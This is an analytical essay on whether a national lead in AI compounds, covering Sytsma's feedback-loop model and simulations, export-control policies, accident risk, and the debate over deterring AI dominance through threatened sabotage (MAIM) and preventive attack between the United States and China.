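Just above the threshold, the lead takes twenty years to double. A little further above it, the leader is a hundred times richer after 12 years. The hundredfold gap is absurd, and it arises because the logarithm of the income ratio grows exponentially in this model, so the ratio soon becomes enormous. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, many of these runs would settle at a very large but finite gap.

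The third route matters when hardware is scarce. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more again. With fast investment, the lead grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

ρ has dropped out, because wanting to use more AI makes no difference without the chips to run it. With λx at −0.15 and λh at −0.2, a leader with μ at 0.1 needs β above 0.15. If μ is 0.05, β must exceed 0.45, and if μ is below about 0.026, even the highest value of β that Sytsma considers is not enough. Sytsma chose the range for μ to correspond to extra spending on AI infrastructure of between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year. The bottom of that range is close to recent spending on cloud computing worldwide, and the top is a wartime effort. In this example, the route opens at about 2.6% of GDP.

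A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader as well as slow it down, because the laggard has less money to overcome the shortage. The Modern War Institute at West Point estimates that the largest American cloud companies spend five times as much as their Chinese counterparts, and counts over four thousand data centres in the United States against roughly four hundred in China. It also considers these advantages less decisive than they first appear.

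In a summary of the full study, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that a cheaper way to build a good model closes the technology gap but not necessarily the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. Sytsma is responding to the release of DeepSeek-R1, which seemed to show that AI leads erode. China's record of building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale could even give it an advantage that does not depend on having the best models.

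### Where the numbers come from

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges, treating every value in a range as equally likely.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology gap's effect on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research becomes obsolete, and for the top of the range, Eth and Davidson |
| λz, deployment gap's effect on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
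| λh, hardware gap's effect on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| μ, income spent on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |
| β and ρ, learning from use and use of better technology | 0 to 1 each | No data |
| τ, strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 | No data |
| Size of the head start in each gap, per year | 0 to 1 | No data |

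The top of the range for λx matters most. Eth and Davidson, in their Forethought paper, estimated that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. They suggested that after full automation of AI research it might double every month or two, adding that "we can only speculate". Sytsma turned this into an upper limit with the formula

λx = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

A doubling time of six months is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma set m, how many times faster software improves after automation, at 4. The share of software progress that improves the economy's technology in general, s, is one half. Sytsma set θ (theta), the share of the speed-up that remains as a gap between the two sides after leaks and imitation, at one quarter. The result is 0.53, rounded down to 0.5.

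The limit would be 0.21 with θ at one tenth and 1.05 with θ at one half. In the comments on Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Kokotajlo held to his earlier view that copying would speed up much less than research, because the people taking a rival's products apart still work at human speed. Davidson replied that the laggard will have AI to do the copying. Their views moved closer once they saw that Kokotajlo was imagining a laggard without comparable AI. A laggard six months behind has AI, but during an intelligence explosion its AI might be far worse than the leader's.

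A more basic problem is that the formula calculates a speed that ignores the existing gap. A leader that alone has automated its research would pull away by about 0.5 a year, however large or small its lead. In the model, λx multiplies the gap, so the leader pulls away faster as the gap grows. The formula and the model agree only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the laggard's.

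The returns to software research, r, would be a better basis for estimating λx. If both sides have automated their research, have the same chips and copy nothing, λx is roughly (1 − 1/r) times the rate at which software is improving. With r at 1.5 and software doubling every six months, λx is about 0.46 a year. Copying that closes 5% of the gap each month would subtract about 0.62, so the gap would shrink even though r is above 1. If software were improving four times as fast, λx before copying would be about 1.85, and the gap would grow despite the copying. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from preliminary evidence that a software-driven explosion is possible. Even in such an explosion, a lead would compound only if software progress widened the gap faster than copying closed it.

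### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating twenty years each time, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and fast or slow investment. The benchmark for an extreme outcome was a leader with a hundred times the laggard's income per person. If the two start out equal, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that benchmark in twenty years. At the highest value of μ, the leader would then spend ten times the laggard's entire output on hardware each year.

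| Head start | Lead fades, fast investment | Lead fades, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changes whether the lead fades, but it makes a growing lead more likely to reach the hundredfold benchmark within twenty years. In the remaining runs, about 28% of the total, the lead was growing but had not reached that benchmark. The leader in those runs was on average only about 30% richer than the laggard after twenty years, so "decisive" is a strong word for some of these advantages.

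The hundredfold gap was reached in 2,024 runs. Self-improvement was present in 1,942 of them, hardware reinvestment drove 80, and the deployment loop alone drove 2. The median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and about 14.5 years without it, though some runs with self-improvement took only three years.

These shares depend on how Sytsma sampled the parameters, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that about 62.5% of the runs had self-improving AI before the simulation began. That only partly explains why self-improvement dominates the results, since about 78% of the runs with self-improvement reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those without. If we assume a 10% chance that self-improvement is strong enough to outpace copying and reweight the runs to match, a hundredfold gap occurs about 13% of the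 time. If we assume a 50% chance, it occurs about 42% of the time. Both figures still depend on treating all values of β and ρ as equally likely, and there is no evidence for that.

The deployment route is rare in the model because of the hardware limit. A leader that deploys AI faster soon reaches that limit, and from then on its lead depends on reinvestment. Sytsma instead attributes the rarity to the narrow set of conditions the route needs, but by a rough calculation, about 86% of the draws without self-improvement satisfy the inequality for that route. The model also applies the hardware limit to leaders with plenty of chips, so it probably makes the deployment route look rarer than it should.

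### When a laggard should act

Sytsma then asked whether a laggard could prevent the hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. One policy, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and infrastructure. In the model, it weakens learning from use and investment in hardware, tightens the hardware limit, and lowers λx. The other, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access.

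| Policy, begun at a fivefold gap | Averted, with self-improvement | Average delay if not averted | Averted, without self-improvement | Average delay if not averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

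Strong denial averted over 90% of the cases driven by accumulation (deployment and hardware), but only about 12% of those with self-improvement. The first figure rests on only about 80 runs. The second is low because strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the self-improving runs have values of up to 0.5. In nearly nine out of ten self-improving draws, λx stays positive even under the strongest policy.

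Sytsma's main conclusion is that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late, because feedback has had less time to build up. A policy that works when the leader is twice as rich may fail when the leader is five or ten times as rich. With self-improvement, strong denial averted about 25% of hundredfold gaps if it began early, and the success rate fell quickly with delay. Without self-improvement, the success rate of strong denial changed little across the early starting points, though weaker versions worked less often with delay. Strength also mattered in those runs, since at a fivefold gap strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial.

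A laggard facing self-improving AI therefore has the most reason to act early but the least chance of success. Acting early roughly doubles its chance of averting the outcome, but it still fails about three times in four. A laggard facing accumulation can wait for clearer evidence if it can act forcefully later. If a laggard thinks the two cases are equally likely and can use strong denial, it averts the outcome about 52% of the time by waiting until the gap is fivefold and about 59% of the time by acting early. The second figure assumes that early action against accumulation works as well as action at a fivefold gap. A laggard capable only of weak measures would lose more by waiting.

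The estimate doesn't account for false alarms, because Sytsma tested the policies only on runs that were going to reach a hundredfold gap. A real laggard would not know that in advance, and almost half of all runs never reached one. Five illustrative scenarios with the same head start followed identical paths until the head start ended, after which some led to parity and others to dominance. A laggard that acts during the head start may provoke a conflict over a lead that would have faded, but if it waits, it may be too late.

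It is also unclear how a laggard would carry out full-stack denial. The measures resemble the export controls that the United States, the leader in AI, has imposed on China, and they require control over something the other side needs, such as advanced chips. A laggard without such control would have to find another way to slow the leader.

### Workers, third countries and military power

All the simulations assume that AI can replace human labour completely. If people remain necessary for some work, deploying more AI adds less to output. Suppose a country has nine times as much AI labour as human labour. With perfect replacement, 10% more AI labour raises total effective labour by about 9%. The increase is about 7.5% if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of labour can replace the other, is 2. Sytsma concludes that imperfect replacement changes the size and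 timing of a decisive economic advantage but does not rule it out. That is convincing if the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, the amount of human labour limits how high effective labour can rise, however much AI is added.

The model also assumes the leader starts with every advantage, although in reality one side could have better technology while the other used AI more widely. In the earlier example with β and ρ at 0.2, suppose the technology leader's AI is 1.65 times as good as its rival's. If the rival has more than about 1.76 times as much AI deployed, measured by its effect on labour, the same feedback eventually puts the rival ahead in both technology and deployment. The side that starts with worse AI could therefore gain a compounding economic lead. This matters for the United States and China, since some analysts think China is stronger at putting AI to use.

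The model also leaves out third countries. Davidson pointed out that the leader would find it much easier to work with ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, than to replace them. If the leader tried to do without them, they could work with the laggard instead and help it partly catch up. Kokotajlo thought that a leader with superintelligence could buy or hack ASML, or hire its suppliers and build the machines itself. They disagree mostly about how capable the leader will be by the time it needs outside help.

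Sytsma does not claim that income determines military or political power. The income gap in the model is per person, and China has about four times as many people as the United States. If American income per person were five times China's, the American economy would be only about 1.2 times as large. A hundredfold gap would far outweigh the difference in population, but even then a poorer country with nuclear weapons might be able to deter a much richer one. Powell's condition depends on how the expected result of a war changes, which the model does not estimate.

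### How accidents could let a laggard overtake

Sytsma assumes that AGI works reliably and stays under human control. Another RAND paper, Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), considers what happens if it often doesn't. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which says that serious failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. AI agents will add unpredictable behaviour to electricity grids, supply chains and other such systems. The country that first develops advanced AI will start to benefit from it, but will also suffer the damage from accidents.

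In Jackson's example, the winner gets advanced AI first and the runner-up gets it later. Both receive the same benefits, but the runner-up manages risk slightly better and has 5% lower costs. If accident costs are slightly below the benefits, the runner-up eventually accumulates more than the winner. If those costs are slightly above the benefits, the winner keeps losing money while the runner-up can make a small gain.

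How soon the runner-up overtakes the leader depends on the size of the costs. The results assume the runner-up starts a year late. In the first column of results, benefits and costs stay constant, as Jackson assumes. In the second, both grow by 10% a year from the time each side gets the technology.

| Winner's accident costs, as a share of its benefits | Overtaken after, if constant | Overtaken after, if growing |
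|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 years | Never |
| 75% | 7.7 years | 13 years |
| 90% | 3.2 years | 3.7 years |

Small differences in safety can therefore matter a great deal, but only if accidents consume most of what AI produces. Jackson describes the costs of AI incidents to date as relatively modest. Growth also favours the winner, because a year's head start is worth more when benefits compound.

A runner-up might also learn from the winner's mistakes and avoid some development costs, which already run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the United States. But accidents can cross borders, and a country with little AI of its own could suffer the damage without the benefits. Jackson recommends preparations that would help no matter who causes an accident, such as limits on what AI agents can do, manual backups for essential services, and plans for isolating a failing system. The national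 strategies of the United States and China both mention AI risk, but Jackson found that neither treats good risk management as a major source of national advantage.

Jackson's argument gives a laggard a peaceful alternative to early action, which is to prepare for accidents and wait for one to set the leader back. Adding accident costs to Sytsma's hardware route shows when this could work. With λx at −0.15, λh at −0.2 and β at 0.3, the lead grows if μ is above about 0.067. A leader with μ at 0.1 would therefore extend its lead, but if accidents consumed 40% of the money it would have invested in hardware, μ would fall to 0.06 and the lead would begin to shrink. If λx is positive, losing that money would slow the leader, but its lead would still grow.

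## The proposal to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage

A laggard could sabotage the leader's project, or threaten to, instead of waiting for an accident. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that a state will disable a rival's AI project if it expects the project to give the rival dominance, and that a leader who knows this will hold back. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

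The prediction holds only if a lead in AI compounds. A popular version of the argument, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, opens with DeepSeek-R1 and the four-year American atomic monopoly, but both are examples of leads that eroded. If AI leads always eroded this way, a laggard could simply catch up.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe two dangers. A leader that loses control of a superintelligent AI puts every country at risk, and a leader that keeps control puts its rivals at risk. Only the second danger is a commitment problem. In the first, the laggard doubts the leader's competence, so a promise of good behaviour would not reassure the laggard.

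Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the forecast that sabotage will restrain the leader from the recommendation that governments should welcome this. Taking the United States as the leader and China as the laggard, Delaney divides the forecast into three premises and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it hold:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
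2. China acts against American AI and delays it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Together these give the forecast a probability of about 25%. For it to be more likely than not, each premise would need a probability of about 80%.

### Why China would not rely on a promise

A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might not want to use it against China. Delaney points out that such a leader would almost certainly win a confrontation but might still suffer serious harm, by losing trade or by exposing its cities to any nuclear weapons that survived. Delaney reserves the term "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a lead so large that even this harm would be negligible.

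China would then depend on the leader's calculation staying the same. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, because international pressure would no longer work. One possible exception is to build the promise into the AI, by instructing it never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. The United States might not want to bind itself so tightly, and China would need a way to check that the AI followed the rule.

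### Whether the lead would be decisive

Delaney and Peter Wildeford argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work, partly because the United States and China seemed only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that a country with fully autonomous AI research could leap far ahead of its rivals. They cited the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who expect AI to speed up research greatly, and argued that governments cannot stake their security on the companies being wrong.

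When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, so the objection is weaker than it looks. But no company had fully automated its research by late 2026, and the heads of AI companies have reasons to describe their products as world-changing. Their forecasts may persuade a government to prepare for a compounding lead even if they aren't good evidence that one is coming.

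In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will offer a chance of total dominance. Many of the benefits will take years to appear because discoveries must be validated and factories built. This makes a sudden collapse in the laggard's position less likely. But the lead could still grow, since leads in Sytsma's model can compound over a decade or more. Krainin also showed that even a gradual shift in power can lead to war.

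### Fearon's argument from nuclear weapons

Fearon rejects the premise for a different reason. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a very large lead in AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

He begins with the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a state devastate its enemy's population without first defeating its army. A country's survival therefore depends much less on the size of its army and economy than it used to. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny. Without nuclear weapons, it would need a powerful ally to protect it from a determined great power. With them, it is fairly safe from invasion. AI might make the United States much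 richer, but the United States is already vastly richer than North Korea and has still been unable to make it stop its weapons programme.

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. Each side's willingness to risk nuclear war therefore matters at least as much as its conventional strength, and a government defending its own existence will usually risk more than one trying to remove it.

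To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. For such a strike to work, thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If the laggard has 300 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying them all is about 5%. Raising the chance for each warhead to 99.9% would raise the overall chance to about 74%, but without a real test the leader could not be sure its estimate was right. The laggard could also add decoys. Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder, because the attacker can overwhelm it or go around it.

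Fearon anticipates the reply that a superintelligence might do things nobody can foresee. If we assume it could have any imaginable ability, he says, no defence against it is possible, and the only rational policy is to destroy all such research everywhere. Racing to build one first would make little sense either, because people could not trust even their own government with so much power. He finds it more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not predict a choice that a general made by tossing a coin in private. It might design a superb weapon, but factories would still have to build it and armed forces would have to learn to use it.

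Fearon does expect AI to have military effects. It could help a country seize territory that a nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital. For example, China might use it to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that better targeting will generally favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross the ground. If each side can break into the other's networks, neither can be sure its own systems will work, which might make both slightly more reluctant to start a war.

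If he is right, the shift in power that matters most is small. The laggard could punish an invader about as well after the leader developed superintelligence as before, so it would have little reason to attack. The destructiveness of nuclear war gives it even less reason, because a more destructive war takes a larger shift in power to provoke.

### Domination without invasion

Fearon's argument leaves out wealth and influence. North Korea is secure, but it is poor and has little influence, and Chinese leaders would not want to be in its position. Delaney counts China as disempowered if it is no longer a great power, even if its government survives. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that a dominant state could use its economic and military strength to limit a rival's AI programme, and that other countries would find this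 strength hard to resist.

Fearon replies that a nuclear-armed state can resist coercion over anything it considers vital. But the leader could make many smaller demands, none worth a nuclear war, and the laggard might lose its allies, export markets and disputed islands one at a time. Fearon's earlier work on small concessions suggests that the laggard might keep conceding rather than fight, and so lose a great deal of power without ever having a good moment to strike.

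Others doubt that the laggard's nuclear weapons would remain secure. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) asked whether AGI would break the system that has kept the superpowers from fighting each other for 70 years. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that alone had superintelligence might be able to undermine it. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more effective, but expects the laggard to respond by building more weapons or protecting them better. That takes time, so the laggard could be unusually vulnerable for a while, although the leader would also need time to turn its AI into working weapons. Fearon thinks a planned attack during such a period is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

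A laggard might also act because it wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail. Miles Brundage and Karl Mueller both make this point in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. For the same reason, Delaney's first premise concerns what China expects rather than what would happen. Delaney gives that premise a 70% probability despite expecting dozens of Chinese warheads to survive an attempt to disable them. According to Mazarr, however, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. They see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best models.

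### Whether the laggard would see it coming

Delaney notes that if AI improves too quickly, China may not notice until it is too late to respond, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. MAIM works best in between, when the improvement takes months or years. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years.

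Even a slow change may be hard to recognise. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* disputes the common assumption that great powers will identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely but thinks it will have more trouble predicting what the technology will do. Many influential people in China also doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, found much of the internal evidence on the company's progress ambiguous.

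In a March 2025 commentary, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Mueller and Iskander Rehman warned that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt their proposals. Their answer supports the recommendation but not the forecast, because a laggard that cannot see a project clearly may attack too early or too late, and a leader that cannot tell what will provoke an attack does not know what to avoid.

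Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, but a company can approach it gradually. Anthropic estimates that AI already leads part of the company's research, and it is unclear how large a share should count as crossing the line. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without precise limits. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. But both sides would recognise an attack on the power grid as hostile, while they might not agree that a company had done anything hostile by giving its AI a little more responsibility each month.

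### What sabotage could achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI development is currently easy to disrupt because it depends on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security. The RAND commentary objects that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Both claims can be true, because destroying a whole industry is much harder than delaying its most advanced project, and MAIM requires only the delay.

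A delay helps the laggard only if it is long enough. A laggard that is six months behind can catch up by setting the leader back six months, if its own work continues undisturbed. The leader would probably retaliate, but retaliation in kind may not worry the laggard much. Mueller and his colleagues compared the exchange to a chess player giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. To deter the laggard, the leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to the laggard's AI, and the laggard might not believe the threat.

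Fearon's argument also applies to an attack by the laggard. The leader has nuclear weapons too, so an open assault on its territory could be disastrous for the attacker. Mueller thinks a limited or ambiguous attack would carry little nuclear risk below some threshold, though nobody can be sure in advance where that threshold lies. China is therefore most likely to choose minor, deniable sabotage, which is also the least likely to cause Delaney's six-month delay. But Mueller observes that if an attack has almost no downside, even a tiny chance of success may make it worthwhile, so a laggard that agreed with Fearon about conquest might still try minor sabotage.

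Lax security makes a company easier to sabotage, but also easier to steal from, and a laggard that can steal each new model may never fall far enough behind to need sabotage. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy their work and then put it to better use. In that case it would want the American projects to keep running. If the leader protects its secrets well enough for its lead to compound, it can probably protect its data centres better too. This makes it harder for the first two of Delaney's premises to both be true.

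A country with no strong AI programme has less to gain from copying. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, since it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that if such a country lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models, it might prefer outright war.

Countries already in conflict would also be less reluctant to use sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Delaney adds that if the United States and China were already fighting over the island, attacks on AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish.

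### Whether the leader would back down

The RAND commentary also objected that the leader would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope to succeed.

A simple calculation shows when this holds. Let V be the value to the leader of completing its project, s the chance that sabotage stops it, c any further damage it suffers if that happens, and W what it can keep by backing down. Carrying on is worth (1 − s)V − sc, so the leader does better to back down if

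s > (V − W)/(V + c).

The table sets V at 10.

| What backing down preserves (W) | Further damage from sabotage (c) | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Not even certainty is enough |
| 4 | 0 | More than 60% |
| 0 | 10 | More than 50% |
| 4 | 10 | More than 30% |

The commentary assumed the first row. In their replies, Hendrycks and Khoja in effect raise W and c. They want to aim the threat at the most dangerous ways of developing AI, so that a leader could switch to safer methods and keep much of the benefit. A leader that persisted would also have to spend heavily on protection and might face more severe attacks. Delaney adds that China may agree to limit its own AI if the United States slows down, in which case the United States would lose much less by backing down.

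The leader may still underestimate s. China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so American officials might assume it was bluffing. They might also refuse to back down for fear of looking weak. Mazarr and his colleagues point out that a side that reaches superintelligence before the attack may be able to prevent it. If so, the threat gives the leader a reason to hurry and to hide its progress.

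Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with minor sabotage and increasing it gradually, so that each step shows how serious the laggard is. They also answer an objection from Wildeford and Delaney by saying that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it. Anonymous sabotage can disable a project, but it makes a poor warning, because a leader that does not know who damaged its data centre, or whether anyone did, cannot tell whose demands to meet.

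### Sabotage and racing as games

A threat of sabotage deters the leader only if the laggard will refrain from sabotage when the leader holds back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the laggard will refrain. Philip Root models the United States and China as two players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but if they play only once, both choose sabotage.

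Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both use sabotage. If only one side uses sabotage, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each side then gains 1 by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does. The leader has no reason to hold back, because the laggard will attack its project either way. Both sides therefore suffer sabotage in Root's game, whereas MAIM predicts that the threat of it will restrain the leader.

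Root found that repeating the game made the competition worse, even though repetition often makes cooperation easier in such games by letting each player punish the other's bad behaviour later. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of striking first also made the competition worse. Cooperation became more plausible when he added dangers that threaten both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

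Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had argued against racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) because of the dangers both sides share. A government has most reason to race if it expects superintelligence to give the winner decisive power. But if it is right, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it wins, and an AI that powerful may also be very hard to control. The assumptions that favour a race therefore also make it self-defeating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) explains that they concluded the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it can rely on the other to do the same.

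*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points to an obstacle. If a catastrophe would harm everyone equally, a country loses as much when its rival builds the dangerous AI as when it does so itself. A country that expects its rival to go ahead can therefore ignore that loss when deciding whether to race. The next table uses the same illustrative numbers for a choice between racing and holding back, but subtracts an expected loss of 5 from both sides if either races.

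| What a country does | Payoff with no shared danger | Payoff with a shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 3 | 3 |
| Races while its rival holds back | 4 | −1 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 1 | −4 |
| Holds back while its rival races | 0 | −5 |

A country always does better to race if there is no danger, but with the danger it does better to hold back if its rival will too, as Katzke and Futerman argue. It still does better to race if its rival races. In this example, holding back is the better choice if the country thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will do the same. If the expected loss were only 2, the chance would have to exceed 50%. Less trust is needed when the shared danger is greater, but both countries have to recognise the danger, because a leader that believes in the prize and dismisses the danger will still race.

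Hendrycks and Khoja hope that sabotage can create the missing trust by forcing countries to accept inspection and verification. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that verification would help only for a time. In its model, verification slows the race while the technology is developing but creates instability near the end, when one side could break out.

### Protection instead of threats

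Mazarr would rather make sabotage harder than build a strategy on it. Under his plan, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect and disperse its AI infrastructure. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for the promises to be enough, so the plan relies mostly on protecting the infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to win or slow the race.

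Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each side could safely wait because it could still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state stays safe by attacking before its rival's project succeeds, so a false alarm is much more likely to start a conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They regard MAIM as a temporary arrangement until countries can verify each other's restraint.

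Protecting the leader's data centres is the better policy if AI leads shrink or grow slowly, because the laggard then has time to catch up or adapt. If a lead compounds quickly, that protection removes one of the few ways the laggard has to stop it. The protection would take time to put in place, and a laggard that saw the work under way might attack before it was finished.

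## Whether the leader or the laggard is likelier to attack

A leader that reached AGI first would have a motive to attack if it saw a rival about to follow, though the debate over mutual sabotage mostly treats the laggard as the attacker. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged war unlikely overall, but thought a country was more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

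A monopolist that fears losing its position is the declining leader in the usual account of shifting power. So the laggard does not automatically become the likelier attacker, even if AI research speeds itself up.

### What would make an attack tempting

Burdette and Demelash took rapid progress towards AGI as given and asked what would follow politically. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables they used:

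- the characteristics of the expected shift in power, such as its speed
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, including excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger

Powell's condition for war includes the shift in power and the costs of war, but not how well an attack would work. It also assumes that a stronger rival will always use its strength to get better terms. A government that expected its rival to leave it alone would have little reason to fight, even over a large shift.

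In the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if governments believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the side that is behind can expect to catch up.

A government would have to believe four things before it decided to go to war, or "roll the iron dice", as Burdette and Demelash put it: that AGI would shift the balance of power decisively and permanently, that the shift would leave the country at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying it, that force could prevent this, and that using force would not start a general war that might end just as badly. If a government had an independent 50% chance of holding each belief, it would hold all four about 6% of the time. Frightened governments probably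 hold several of them together, so the real figure could be higher, but the calculation shows why war may be unlikely even if AGI alarms everyone.

Governments also have less dangerous options than attacking. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) counts racing harder and restricting exports as forms of preventive action, and notes that preventive war has been rare.

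The low estimate applies to war. The revised study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which can be much smaller than wars. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as preventive attacks, and lists researchers, investors, data centres and chip factories as possible targets.

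### The trajectory behind each attack

Burdette and Demelash reached their conclusion by analyzing three scenarios for preventive action. They compared two aims, preventing a monopoly and preserving one, and each makes sense under a different expectation about the lead.

A laggard has reason to attack to prevent a monopoly if it expects the leader's advantage to compound after AGI, or at least to last. The country that is ahead before AGI could attack for the same reason if it thought its rival was about to overtake it and reach AGI first.

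A leader has reason to fight to preserve its monopoly on AGI only if it expects to lose it otherwise. If its lead were growing so fast that the laggard could never threaten it again, it would become safer every year without fighting. This is consistent with the finding that the danger is greatest when governments expect a lasting first-mover advantage, if the advantage lasts only for a country that has had AGI to itself for long enough. Suppose the leader needs two years to turn AGI into weapons and defences that no rival could match, but expects the laggard to have its own AGI in six months. An attack that delayed the laggard by another 18 months would give the leader enough time to make its lead permanent.

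| | Laggard attacks to prevent a monopoly | Leader attacks to preserve a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before anyone has AGI | After the leader has AGI and before the laggard does |
| Expected trajectory | The lead will last or compound | The lead will erode |
| Knowledge of what AGI can do | Forecasts and rumours | Direct experience |
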